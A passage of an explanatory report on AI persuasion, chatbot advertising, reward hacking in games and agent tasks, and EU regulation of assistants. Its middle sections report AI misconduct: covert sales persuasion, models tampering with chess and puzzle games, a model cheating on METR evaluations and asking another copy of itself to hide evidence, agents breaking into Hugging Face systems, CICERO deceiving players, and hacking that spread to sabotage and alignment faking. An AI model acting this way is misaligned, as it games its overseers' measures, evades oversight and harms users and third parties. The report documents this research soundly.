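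The main reason seems to be how much the models write. Their messages averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the models were limited to human speed and length, they did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut factual claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion well, whether or not the claims were true, and people mostly could not tell which ones were false.

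In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional fundraiser, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with a non-political chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers raised it by 7p. The fundraisers came from a company that had raised money for the charity for years, but they may have been used to speaking to donors in person.

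In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Among those who replied, AI's effect on political opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. The researchers didn't test repeated conversations, which might have more lasting effects.

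The researchers had told the models to persuade, so the results show only what the models can do on request, not that ordinary assistants try to change people's political views or that tuning an assistant for engagement would make it do so.

### Selling through a conversation

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested what happens when an assistant is used to sell products in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read ebooks to choose one from a large catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot. The software randomly selected a fifth of the books as "sponsored", so about 20% of people would choose a sponsored book if they ignored the promotion.

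| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, first in the list but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

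The chat format by itself made little difference, and the gap between the first two rows could be chance. But the share of people who chose a sponsored book more than doubled when the chatbot was told to persuade them. The warning and labels didn't reduce that share by a statistically significant amount. When the chatbot hid its intentions, it persuaded fewer people, but hardly anyone could identify what it was promoting.

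The models praised the sponsored books and often undersold the others by adding warnings or describing them briefly and flatly. These two tactics were most strongly linked to people's choices, followed by tailoring the pitch to the reader. The researchers didn't control which tactics the models used, so the links don't prove that the tactics caused the choices.

Participants could then swap their book for $1. Those the chatbot had tried to persuade kept theirs about as often as everyone else. When they learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept them fell by only about five percentage points. But the books were free to participants and priced under $10, and people may be more careful when spending their own money on a laptop or a pension.

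Companies have reason to be interested in these results because 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products, according to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite. Their experiment did not test the advertising in any existing assistant.

In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a test of ads in ChatGPT for logged-in American adults on its Free and Go plans. The ads appear below the answer, separated from it and labelled as sponsored. OpenAI chooses them based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and responses to earlier ads, according to the trade site BestMediaInfo, but OpenAI says it keeps conversations private from advertisers.

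OpenAI also says in the same announcement that ads do not influence answers, which it optimises for what is "most helpful to you". The Hans India's *OpenAI Begins Testing Ads on ChatGPT, Promises Answers Will Stay Independent* reports that chief executive Sam Altman promised the company would not accept money to influence an answer. The company's advertising principles also rule out optimising for engagement, according to MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format*.

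If OpenAI keeps these promises, its ads are more like the neutral chatbot in the experiment than the persuasive one, because the model doesn't argue for the sponsored product. But if a company trained its model on how long people stayed or how much advertising revenue each conversation earned, the model could learn to give answers that suit advertisers, even if no advertiser had paid for a particular answer. These sources contain no evidence that OpenAI does this, and its stated principles exclude it.

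Recommendations can also become more personal without any advertising. Google's Personal Intelligence lets AI Mode use a person's Gmail and Photos. Someone who asks where to take their parents for dinner could get a suggestion based on a hotel booking in their email and pictures of meals they have enjoyed. The same details would help a model tailor a sales pitch. Whether the model uses personal data to help the user or a seller depends on how the developer trains and instructs it.

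### Remedies and their limits

Platforms could rank posts by what people say they value instead of by what holds their attention. To simulate this, Milli and colleagues took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting timeline was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other political side. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other. Breaking ties in favour of the less hostile tweet avoided much of this problem. However, the pool of tweets was tiny, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it.

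For assistants, the timing of feedback also matters. A thumbs-up records what users say they like straight after the reply, when flattery is likely to work best. If the developer asked again a week later, users might report bad advice or a flight the assistant never booked. They might not report successful persuasion, though. Most people who had kept a sponsored book still wanted it after learning about the promotion, so the conversation may have changed the preference the developer would be asking about.

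User controls can help people who know what they want to avoid. OpenAI said that people on the Free plan in its test could turn off ads in exchange for fewer free messages a day, or pay for a plan without ads. But turning something off doesn't always undo its effects, as the experiment on X showed. A setting also can't easily remove a tendency that training has put into a model's weights. OpenAI reduced GPT-4o's sycophancy by changing the model's standing instructions, but still had to bring back the earlier version.

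The book experiment gives fairly good support for keeping advertising out of the model's answers, because sponsored books had little advantage when the chatbot described them neutrally. Labelling ads is not enough if the answers are still written to persuade. Outsiders can't confirm that a company keeps ads and answers separate without seeing the model's instructions and how it behaves, so Salvi and colleagues suggest independent audits. This separation also doesn't prevent sycophancy, which appeared in the faulty GPT-4o update that OpenAI released more than nine months before it began testing ads.

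Developers could also make assistants write less, since AI lost its advantage over the debaters when it had to write short, slow messages. But people who talked to the restricted AI felt they had learned less, and the restriction would slow down useful answers as well as manipulative ones.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to hold back models with serious behavioural problems, even if users liked them. These tests will miss a model that misbehaves with only a few people unless they include conversations with similar people. Williams and colleagues suggest checking the model's replies on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, but usually only the developer has such conversations.

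## What happens when training that worked in games is used for tasks in the world?

Reinforcement learning suits games so well partly because a win at chess, unlike a user's approval, is exactly what the designers want. The rules are also fixed, and losing does no harm outside the game, so AlphaZero could start with random moves and lose as many games as necessary.

Developers now use the same kind of training for agents that write software, do research and operate computers, where these conditions often fail:

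| Task | Are the rules fixed? | Does the score match the goal? | What does a failure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes, and the software accepts only legal moves | Yes | One game |
| Coding | Partly, but an agent may be able to change the files that check its work | Only as far as the tests go | Little in an isolated copy, a lot in a live system |
| Research | No | Seldom, since nobody can quickly check whether a new finding is true and important | Wasted money, or a false result that others rely on |
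| Computer use | No, because websites and programs change | Partly, since a completed order may be the wrong order | Possibly a payment or deletion that nobody can reverse |

Suppose an agent has to write a program that doubles any number, and three tests check that 2 gives 4, 3 gives 6 and 5 gives 10. A program that stores those three answers passes every test but fails on 7. If training rewards passing the tests, it rewards this program as much as a real solution. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means scoring well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not intend.

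Developers can train agents in isolated copies of real systems, where mistakes do little harm, as in games. But the score used in training may still not measure what developers want, and an agent that can use a whole computer has far more ways to raise it than a program that can only move chess pieces.

### The boat that didn't finish the race

Even in a game, the score can differ from the goal. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI had assumed that the points would reflect progress in the race.

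The agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, hitting three targets each time they reappeared. Circling can score more than racing to the finish. For example, a boat that could hit 30 targets on a 96-second run to the finish would hit 36 in the same time if it circled past three targets every eight seconds. The agent caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

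Google DeepMind (2020) attributes the mistake to faulty reward shaping. Shaping means giving an agent small rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. It is safe if each reward equals the change in some measure of the agent's position, such as the share of the course it has completed. Under that rule, a boat that goes from 40% to 45% and back to 40% gains 5 and loses 5, so circling earns nothing. In the game, the boat gained points for hitting targets but lost none when it circled back.

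OpenAI suggested training an agent to imitate people, asking people to rate its play, or training it on many games so that it learns the usual goal of a race. It warned that with the last approach, an agent trained on racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might treat doing so as unimportant where the stakes were higher.

### Palisade's chess study

The boat stayed within its game, but in early 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies the risks of AI systems, published a test in which language models could also interfere with the game itself. Palisade told each model to win as Black against Stockfish, which was far stronger than any of them. According to *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025), the models entered their moves through a command line that also gave them access to the computer running the game. They could write out their reasoning, so the researchers could see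 some of what led to each action.

Palisade ran hundreds of trials between 10 January and 13 February. These results come from López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, and, for the effect of the changed prompt, from Klein, in *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*:

| Model | How often it tried to interfere with the game |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 37% of trials |
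| DeepSeek R1 | 11% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Almost never, but more than two-thirds of trials when the prompt stressed how strong Stockfish was |
| o3-mini and QwQ-32B-Preview | Never without special prompting |

Most attempts failed. Only o1-preview won any games this way, and it won 6%. The finished version of o1 did not interfere, according to Klein, so the behaviour wasn't common to all reasoning models.

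Critics objected that the models had broken no rule they had been given. The biologist Carl Bergstrom called it "anthropomorphizing wildly" to give a model a task and then accuse it of cheating for using the actions available. David Joerg of Chess.com compared the test to asking a machine to get from A to B without banning jetpacks. Their view fits one model's written reasoning that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game", as quoted in Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it’s losing*.

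The objection weakens any claim that the models were disobedient or malicious. It weakens the case for concern less, because people rarely list everything an agent must not do. If the objection is right, the behaviour should stop when the instructions forbid it, which researchers can test.

Two 2026 studies tested this with newer models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues) found that five models exploited flaws in puzzle games less often when told to follow the rules, and less often still when the prompt explicitly banned hacking, but the rate did not fall to zero. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner) found that naming the exact exploit to avoid nearly eliminated it in a simulated sales job but helped much less in coding tasks. Clear rules therefore solve part of the problem, but developers can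 only forbid exploits they have thought of.

### When cheating spoils the measurement

By 2026, this behaviour was frequent enough to make a leading model hard to evaluate. METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of two hours, for example, would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. In June 2026, METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It counted an attempt as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task disallowed. METR detected cheating at a higher rate than in any other public model it had tested with the same software.

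The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

An example shows why the order comes out this way. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves four properly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if cheating counts as success, and 57% (4/7) if the three tasks it cheated on are excluded. The first rate puts the model's time horizon below eight hours, and the other two put it above.

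None of the three methods measures what the model could have done without cheating. The model may have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on, in which case the 11.3-hour estimate is too low. Excluding the cases where it cheated removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR considers none of the figures robust. It judged from other test scores and the general trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

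METR also found it reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. OpenAI had noticed incidents in its own use of the model and reported them, which suggests that it might also notice more dangerous tendencies. But in some incidents the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, and METR says that a sharp fall in visible misbehaviour could mean that later models had learned to hide it. Outsiders would need deep access to OpenAI's systems to tell whether misbehaviour had really declined. OpenAI also had to approve the published evaluation, although METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

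Failures during an evaluation can affect people outside it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### Was CICERO honest?

Unlike reward hacking, which goes against the designers' intentions, deception can be part of playing a game well. A poker program has to bluff, and Ataraxos has to disguise its pieces in Stratego. CICERO, Meta's player for the negotiation game Diplomacy, is a harder case because Meta had tried to make it honest. Meta trained it partly on truthful messages and said it was "largely honest and helpful" and would "never intentionally backstab" its allies.

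Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *AI Deception*, using transcripts of CICERO's games. In one game, CICERO played France and agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England to defend that area, and let Germany know when England believed it. In another conversation, after ten minutes offline, it said it had been on the phone with its girlfriend. Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some aim other than the truth, which a program can do without having beliefs or intentions of its own.

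Meta's method can explain some broken promises. CICERO planned its moves first and wrote messages to match, so a promise could be accurate when sent and become false when the plan changed. Park and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain the North Sea case, because the plan against England came before the promise.

They also call CICERO "an expert liar", which goes further than their evidence. A few striking transcripts can show that it lied, but not how often it lied or whether lying helped it win. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran about two dozen games between CICERO and people. CICERO won nearly all of them, but it was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine.

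Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of CICERO play 180 games against each other, with different limits on what they could say. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, and the true effect could have been zero. Playing as France, the easiest country, added 2.8 centres compared with playing as a typical country. CICERO's strength therefore came mostly from its strategy. Talking may matter more against people, who can form friendships and hold grudges.

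Both findings can be true. CICERO deceived people despite Meta's efforts, but less than human players do. Neither finding shows that it would have deceived anyone outside Diplomacy, the only task it was built for.

General-purpose models can play games that involve deception, and they are also used for other tasks. Park and colleagues cite an experiment with a social-deduction game in which GPT-4 eliminated players and convinced the survivors that it was innocent. In Game Arena's Werewolf tests, models also had to lie when they played the werewolves. These results show that a model can deceive when the rules reward it. To learn whether training on such a game makes a model less honest elsewhere, researchers would have to train a model on one and then test it on ordinary tasks.

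### Games as a place to look for the problem

One reply is that games are a good place for such behaviour to appear, because researchers can observe it without anyone getting hurt. Roth and colleagues built their tests on this idea, using 21 text games, including Wordle, Sudoku and Battleship. They gave each model a mock file system and planted opportunities to cheat. Because they knew where the opportunities were, software could detect when a model used one, without a person or another model having to judge.

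The table shows how often four of the 12 models they ranked took each kind of opportunity at least once in a series of three games:

| Model | Read the hidden solution | Exploited a bug in the game | Read the opponent's instructions | Tampered with the opponent's input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
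| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
| Average of all 12 | 13% | 35% | 18% | 4% |

The models generally cheated more as the puzzles got harder, much as Palisade's models did against an opponent they couldn't beat. Threatening to replace a model if it lost made little difference, and Claude and Gemini cheated less under pressure. In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once nearly always did so again.

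Some of these cases may be innocent. The standard prompt didn't forbid reading other files, so a model might have opened one while exploring, and a weak model might have triggered a bug by accident. But models used one exploit repeatedly and broke rules they had acknowledged in their written reasoning, which suggests that many cases were not accidents.

The table also shows a limit of testing in games. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of series, so a good result on one test is weak evidence of a good result on another, even among games. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found a few cases in which models wrote that they might be under evaluation, but such comments can reveal only part of what a model has recognised. It is therefore easier to show with a game that a model tends to cheat than to show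 that it doesn't.

### Does reward hacking spread from one task to another?

A chess program that can only choose legal moves cannot learn to tamper with the game. The risk comes from rewarding a model in settings with loopholes, whether or not they are games. How serious the risk is depends on whether the model learns one trick or a general habit of exploiting loopholes.

The most direct evidence comes from *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), which used a number puzzle. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 26, for example, a model should answer 3 × 7 + 5. It could also earn the reward by altering the problem or the program that checked its answer. Of eight small models trained on the puzzle with reinforcement learning, only two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at arithmetic.

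Khalifa and colleagues then took the models that had rarely cheated and, before reinforcement learning, trained them to imitate about 15,600 solutions written by a stronger model, o4-mini. All of these solutions had passed the check, but o4-mini had cheated in 1.2% of them without being asked to. After reinforcement learning, one model with seven billion weights cheated on 96% of puzzles, while another, Llama 3.1 8B, still hardly cheated at all.

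The cheating carried over to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Among solutions that passed the tests the model could see, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model identified the cheating, and its agreement with human judges ranged from moderate to substantial. On the puzzle, the second model had disabled the check, but on HumanEval the models mostly wrote the expected answers into their code, so they seem to have learned to look for shortcuts in general. Because the puzzle was also a small programming task, the result shows that cheating can spread from one kind of code to another, but not that it can spread from games to everything else.

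Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, comparing four pairs of open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, which used mainly mathematics and code. The rate of exploiting flaws rose by between 32% and 170%, so a model that had exploited them in 10% of trials would now do so in 13% to 27%. On average, the rate roughly quadrupled in coding tasks and rose by 43% in the others. In one non-coding task, the model worked in customer service and had to send every customer a link for rating its work. The researchers checked whether it left the link out more often for angry customers.

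Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models had practised exploits in training or had picked up a style of reasoning that leads to them. They didn't test long coding projects or computer use, where agents have the most freedom.

Skill at finding loopholes can also carry over to new rules. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained a model to find loopholes in historical regulations. On invented rulebooks it had never seen, the best version of the model found over 15 percentage points more of the planted loopholes than models trained on those rulebooks did. Because the model was trained to find loopholes, this result is evidence about ability, not about whether a model would use loopholes when it shouldn't.

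The most worrying claim is that reward hacking leads to other kinds of misbehaviour. Khalifa and colleagues describe research in which Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tests went on to cooperate with malicious users, sabotage safety-related code and pretend to share their developers' goals. They did not look for such effects in their own models, and they say it is still unknown how far reward hacking spreads beyond code.

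Their experiments suggest two remedies. When they removed the cheating examples before training, the model hardly cheated at all and solved about 78% of the puzzles, the best result of any method they tried. Reducing the reward for cheating cut the 38% rate on HumanEval to 15%, still well above the original 3%. Both remedies need a way to recognise cheating. Programs can check the arithmetic in a number puzzle or detect that a file has changed, but they can't yet check in the same way whether a piece of research is sound.

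## How do laws written for search engines and feeds apply to general models?

Developers can choose whether to run many of the checks for manipulation, reward hacking and wrong answers. Laws can require some of these checks, but most of the relevant laws date from when search engines, feeds and AI models were separate products. The European Union adopted its main law on online services, the Digital Services Act (DSA), in October 2022, a month before OpenAI launched ChatGPT.

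The DSA regulates a service according to what it does and how many people use it. The EU's AI Act, which followed in 2024, also regulates general-purpose models, whatever products use them. Whether a model falls under the Act's strictest rules for models depends mainly on how much computation went into training it.

The two approaches can treat the same system very differently, as they do with YouTube's PLUM. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. PLUM uses about 900 million weights for each token, so its continued pre-training on 260 billion tokens took roughly 1.4 × 10^21 operations, not counting the earlier training of the Gemini model it started from. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in its strictest class above 10^25 operations, about 7,000 times as many. But the DSA puts YouTube, where PLUM helps choose videos, in its own strictest class because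 of YouTube's huge audience. ChatGPT has both a huge audience and very large models, so both laws apply.

### Why ChatGPT counts as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest services, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine". ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the law's top tier, according to *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*, a report by the law firm Pinsent Masons.

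The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format", so a written paragraph can be a search result. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine because it responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web". On this reasoning, ChatGPT doesn't have to search the web for every prompt to qualify.

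The threshold for the top tier is 45 million average monthly users in the EU. OpenAI reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT search over the six months to 31 March 2026, according to Search Engine Journal. The figure rose to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September, according to OpenAI's compliance page, *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. Neither figure includes people who use ChatGPT without its search features.

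OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties. It must assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* lists illegal content and harm to minors, well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security among these risks. An outside auditor must check OpenAI's compliance every year. OpenAI must also give approved researchers access to data, keep a public archive of advertisements and offer a version of any recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling. The maximum fine is 6% of global annual revenue.

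Some of these duties will be awkward to apply to an assistant. OpenAI must assess risks every year and before it releases any function likely to have a critical effect on them. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) points out that generative AI changes faster than most online services. Google, for example, changed the model behind AI Mode several times in about 15 months. A new model can change every answer without adding a function that users would notice, and there is little guidance on when such a change requires a new assessment.

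The profiling rule has a similar problem. A company that runs a feed can offer a list that ignores the user's history. If ChatGPT recommends a restaurant because it remembers that the user is vegetarian, it is less clear whether the reply comes from a "recommender system".

### Does the law cover the whole conversation?

The main dispute is over how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites an example from the news site Politico. The DSA should apply if someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the person then discusses whom to vote for, even though that discussion could influence their vote more.

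Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point to Snapchat as a precedent for covering only part of an app in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The Commission put Snapchat in the top tier for its social network but left out its messaging service. They argue that the DSA could still cover ChatGPT's chat function, because a company must assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function could qualify as one. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* reports that the Commission says it can investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and related systems, but that power doesn't settle which conversations OpenAI must assess.

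The way ChatGPT works favours the broader reading. Search is a tool that the model can call partway through a conversation. In a discussion about voting, it might look up the candidates' policies for one reply and write the next without searching. On the narrow reading, the law could cover the first reply but not the second, although a language model writes both. OpenAI could also reduce what it has to assess by making the model search less often, which might make its answers less accurate.

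A more basic objection is that ChatGPT may not fall under the DSA at all, because the law covers "intermediary services", which transmit or store information supplied by others. In October 2025, the law professor Joan Barata doubted that ChatGPT fitted any of the DSA's three main categories (mere conduit, caching and hosting), according to Tech Policy Press' *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA*. This objection is weaker for search, where ChatGPT draws on pages written by other people, than for a conversation in which the model produces all the text. A 2026 article on Verfassungsblog, a legal scholarship site, instead calls for a functional reading of the law, arguing that chatbots are replacing traditional search and that excluding them would put form above function.

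The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform, the category for social media and marketplaces. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposes treating it as a hybrid of search engine and platform. Platforms have a legal protection known as safe harbour, which limits their liability for material that users upload, so OpenAI might have welcomed the platform label. But Stan argues that extending the label to a chatbot would imply that the model's output is somebody else's content.

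The closest thing to a test of the broader reading involves X's chatbot, Grok, and began before ChatGPT's designation. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) writes that users asked Grok in late 2025 and early 2026 to alter photographs of real people, including children, and that the resulting images included at least 23,000 of child sexual abuse. None of the three annual risk reports X had produced mentioned Grok as a possible risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have assessed Grok because it was either part of X or a related system, and wants the Commission to use its investigation of the case to define "related system".

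A ruling against X would help the case for covering ChatGPT's conversations but wouldn't settle it, because Grok's images spread on a social network that the DSA already covered, whereas most ChatGPT conversations stay private. Before the designation, a Commission source told Agence Europe that ChatGPT was like a search engine and that the conclusion would have been different if it had been part of a social network, as Grok is (*ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform*).

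Google considered chatbot conversations in its latest risk assessments without waiting for a ruling. The assessments cover the risks of people using AI to think about suicide and forming unhealthy relationships with chatbots, according to Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. The Commission has also consulted on new election guidelines for the largest platforms and search engines, focused on generative AI, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU push targets AI-fuelled threats to election integrity*. Neither step settles what the law requires of ChatGPT, and Vergnolle was still asking for a clear definition of related systems in December.

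### What the AI Act adds

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to disclose information about their training data and explain how they protect intellectual property, according to The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025). The EU's AI Office began supervising new models in August 2026 and will begin supervising older ones in August 2027.

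Developers of models in the strictest class must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A model with 100 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens would fall into this class, since 6 × 100 billion × 20 trillion is 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

The DSA and the AI Act define "systemic risk" differently. Under the DSA, it means harm from how a service works or how people use it, such as the spread of false claims about an election. Under the AI Act, it means large-scale harm from a model's most advanced capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or attack computer networks.

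| Subject | DSA, for ChatGPT as a search engine | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | One possible way to reduce a risk | Compulsory for the strictest class |
| Recommender settings | An option without profiling | No equivalent duty |
| Advertising records | A public archive | No equivalent duty |
| Researcher access | Approved researchers can request data | No equivalent right |
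| Systemic risk | Harm from the service and its use | Harm from the capabilities of models in the strictest class |
| Maximum fine | 6% of global annual revenue | 3% of global annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with annual revenue of €50 billion could be fined up to €3 billion under the DSA and up to €1.5 billion under the AI Act.

The AI Act's introductory text includes a rule to limit duplication. When a very large search engine uses a model, the developer's risk work under the DSA can count towards the matching duties in the AI Act, unless the model poses significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover. For instance, a study of ChatGPT's effect on elections wouldn't show whether the model can help someone break into a bank's computers, so OpenAI would still have to test for that. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, the two sets of duties still "do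 not map neatly" onto each other.

### Access to Google's search data

Competition law affects whether an assistant can find good information without depending on Google. Google's ranking system learns from many months of clicks, which a new rival doesn't have. This lack of data matters most for rare queries. If ten people a year search for a hinge for a particular old dishwasher, Google may have recorded which page helped them, while a small search engine may never have received the query.

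The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules for a few dominant "gatekeepers", including Google. On 16 July 2026, the Commission specified how Google must share four kinds of search data with rivals: what people typed, which results Google showed, how it ranked them and which ones people clicked. Almost no one had accepted Google's earlier offer, according to European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation*. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) explains that the decision expressly includes AI services with a search function, but that a chatbot must meet the DMA's own definition of a search engine to qualify. ChatGPT's designation under the Digital Services Act (DSA) helps its case but does not guarantee access.

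Google must first make the data anonymous, which takes more than removing names and account numbers. If someone searches for a neighbour's name and the word "bankruptcy", the query contains information about both people, but the DMA's anonymity requirement protects only the person searching. The neighbour's details may still be personal data under the EU's general privacy law. Recipients must also agree not to try to identify people, and independent auditors will check the safeguards. European Law Blog raises the question of what would happen if a national privacy regulator found these safeguards inadequate even though Google had followed the Commission's instructions.

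Google challenged the order in the EU's General Court on 29 September and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, saying that sharing the data "risks serious harm to the privacy of European users", according to CNA's *Google asks EU court to suspend order to open up*. The Commission says the order protects personal data. If the order stands, Google must start sharing the data by January 2027, according to Cybernews' *Google challenges EU search data order for AI rivals*. A related decision requires Google to give rival assistants access to Android features such as voice activation.

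The American antitrust case led to similar remedies. In September 2025, the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but ordered it to share some of its index and user data with qualified competitors, which can include AI companies. It also banned exclusive distribution contracts for Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, partly to stop Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department appealed the following month.

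Both sets of remedies treat assistants as possible competitors to search engines. The remedies could help an AI company build its own index and ranking system instead of paying to use someone else's. They wouldn't make the company's model more truthful or its advertising more transparent.

### Letting publishers refuse AI answers

British regulators have focused on the websites whose text is used in AI answers. Publishers could already use Google's settings to keep their text out of AI Overviews, but these settings also shortened or removed the description under their ordinary search result. A newspaper that opted out to avoid losing readers to the summary therefore risked getting fewer clicks from the ordinary results too.

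The Competition and Markets Authority's rule, proposed in January 2026, lets a publisher refuse to let Google use its pages in AI search features and still appear in ordinary results. This gives publishers some bargaining power, but only if enough of them opt out. A gardening site that opts out alone still loses visits to answers based on its competitors' pages, but if all the gardening sites opted out, Google would have much less to summarise.

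A case in Türkiye shows another weakness of opt-outs. Google introduced one there on 31 August 2026 and said using it wouldn't hurt publishers' ordinary rankings, but publishers still worried about the effects. The country's competition board decided that a publisher's failure to opt out didn't prove it had made a free and informed choice, according to BASEAK's *When Search Becomes The Answer* (2026). On 8 October, the board ordered Google to set out conditions for using publishers' content in AI Overviews and AI Mode.

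### What the rules leave uncovered

An assistant that never searches the web would fall outside the DSA's definition of a search engine, however many people relied on its advice. An assistant with 44 million monthly search users in the EU would fall below the threshold for the DSA's strictest duties. The AI Act could still apply to the models behind both, but it wouldn't require an advertising archive or give researchers access to data.

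The public also learns little under these rules about what developers train assistants to achieve. The AI Act requires most developers of general-purpose models to document what a model "is designed to optimise for", but they only have to show this to regulators that ask for it. The Act also bans manipulative techniques that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A chatbot that steers people towards a sponsored book, as in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, probably wouldn't cause enough harm to be banned. The DSA's archive would record paid advertisements, but it might miss a model's learned tendency to favour advertisers.

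Researchers may also have less public data to study than they do on social media. The DSA gives them a right to publicly accessible data, which on a social network includes millions of posts. ChatGPT's answers are mostly private. Researchers can ask it their own questions, but to learn how it responds to vulnerable users, they would need access to real conversations or to OpenAI's internal tests.

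One argument for extending the strictest duties to all conversations is the evidence that assistants can be very persuasive. An assistant can change someone's mind without searching the web, so a rule that applies only when it searches is poorly matched to the risk.

Privacy is a good reason for caution, because people tell assistants things they would never post in public. A duty to monitor conversations or share them with researchers could expose those secrets. Regulators could reduce this risk by requiring tests with simulated users and publishing only summary figures, though these tests might miss rare cases. Companies would also face more overlap between the DSA and the AI Act. PYMNTS notes that the American government strongly opposes the DSA, especially when the EU applies it to American companies.

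On 17 September 2026, the European Commission proposed a narrower extension, the EU-KIDS Act, which would explicitly impose duties on general-purpose chatbots, whether or not they search the web. According to *EU-KIDS-Act* (2026), a German-language guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, these duties would cover design, testing, monitoring and parental controls, with fines of up to 6% of global revenue. Chatbots limited to specific purposes, such as some customer service bots, wouldn't count as general-purpose. The proposal focuses on minors, so it would do little for an adult whose assistant encourages a bad decision.

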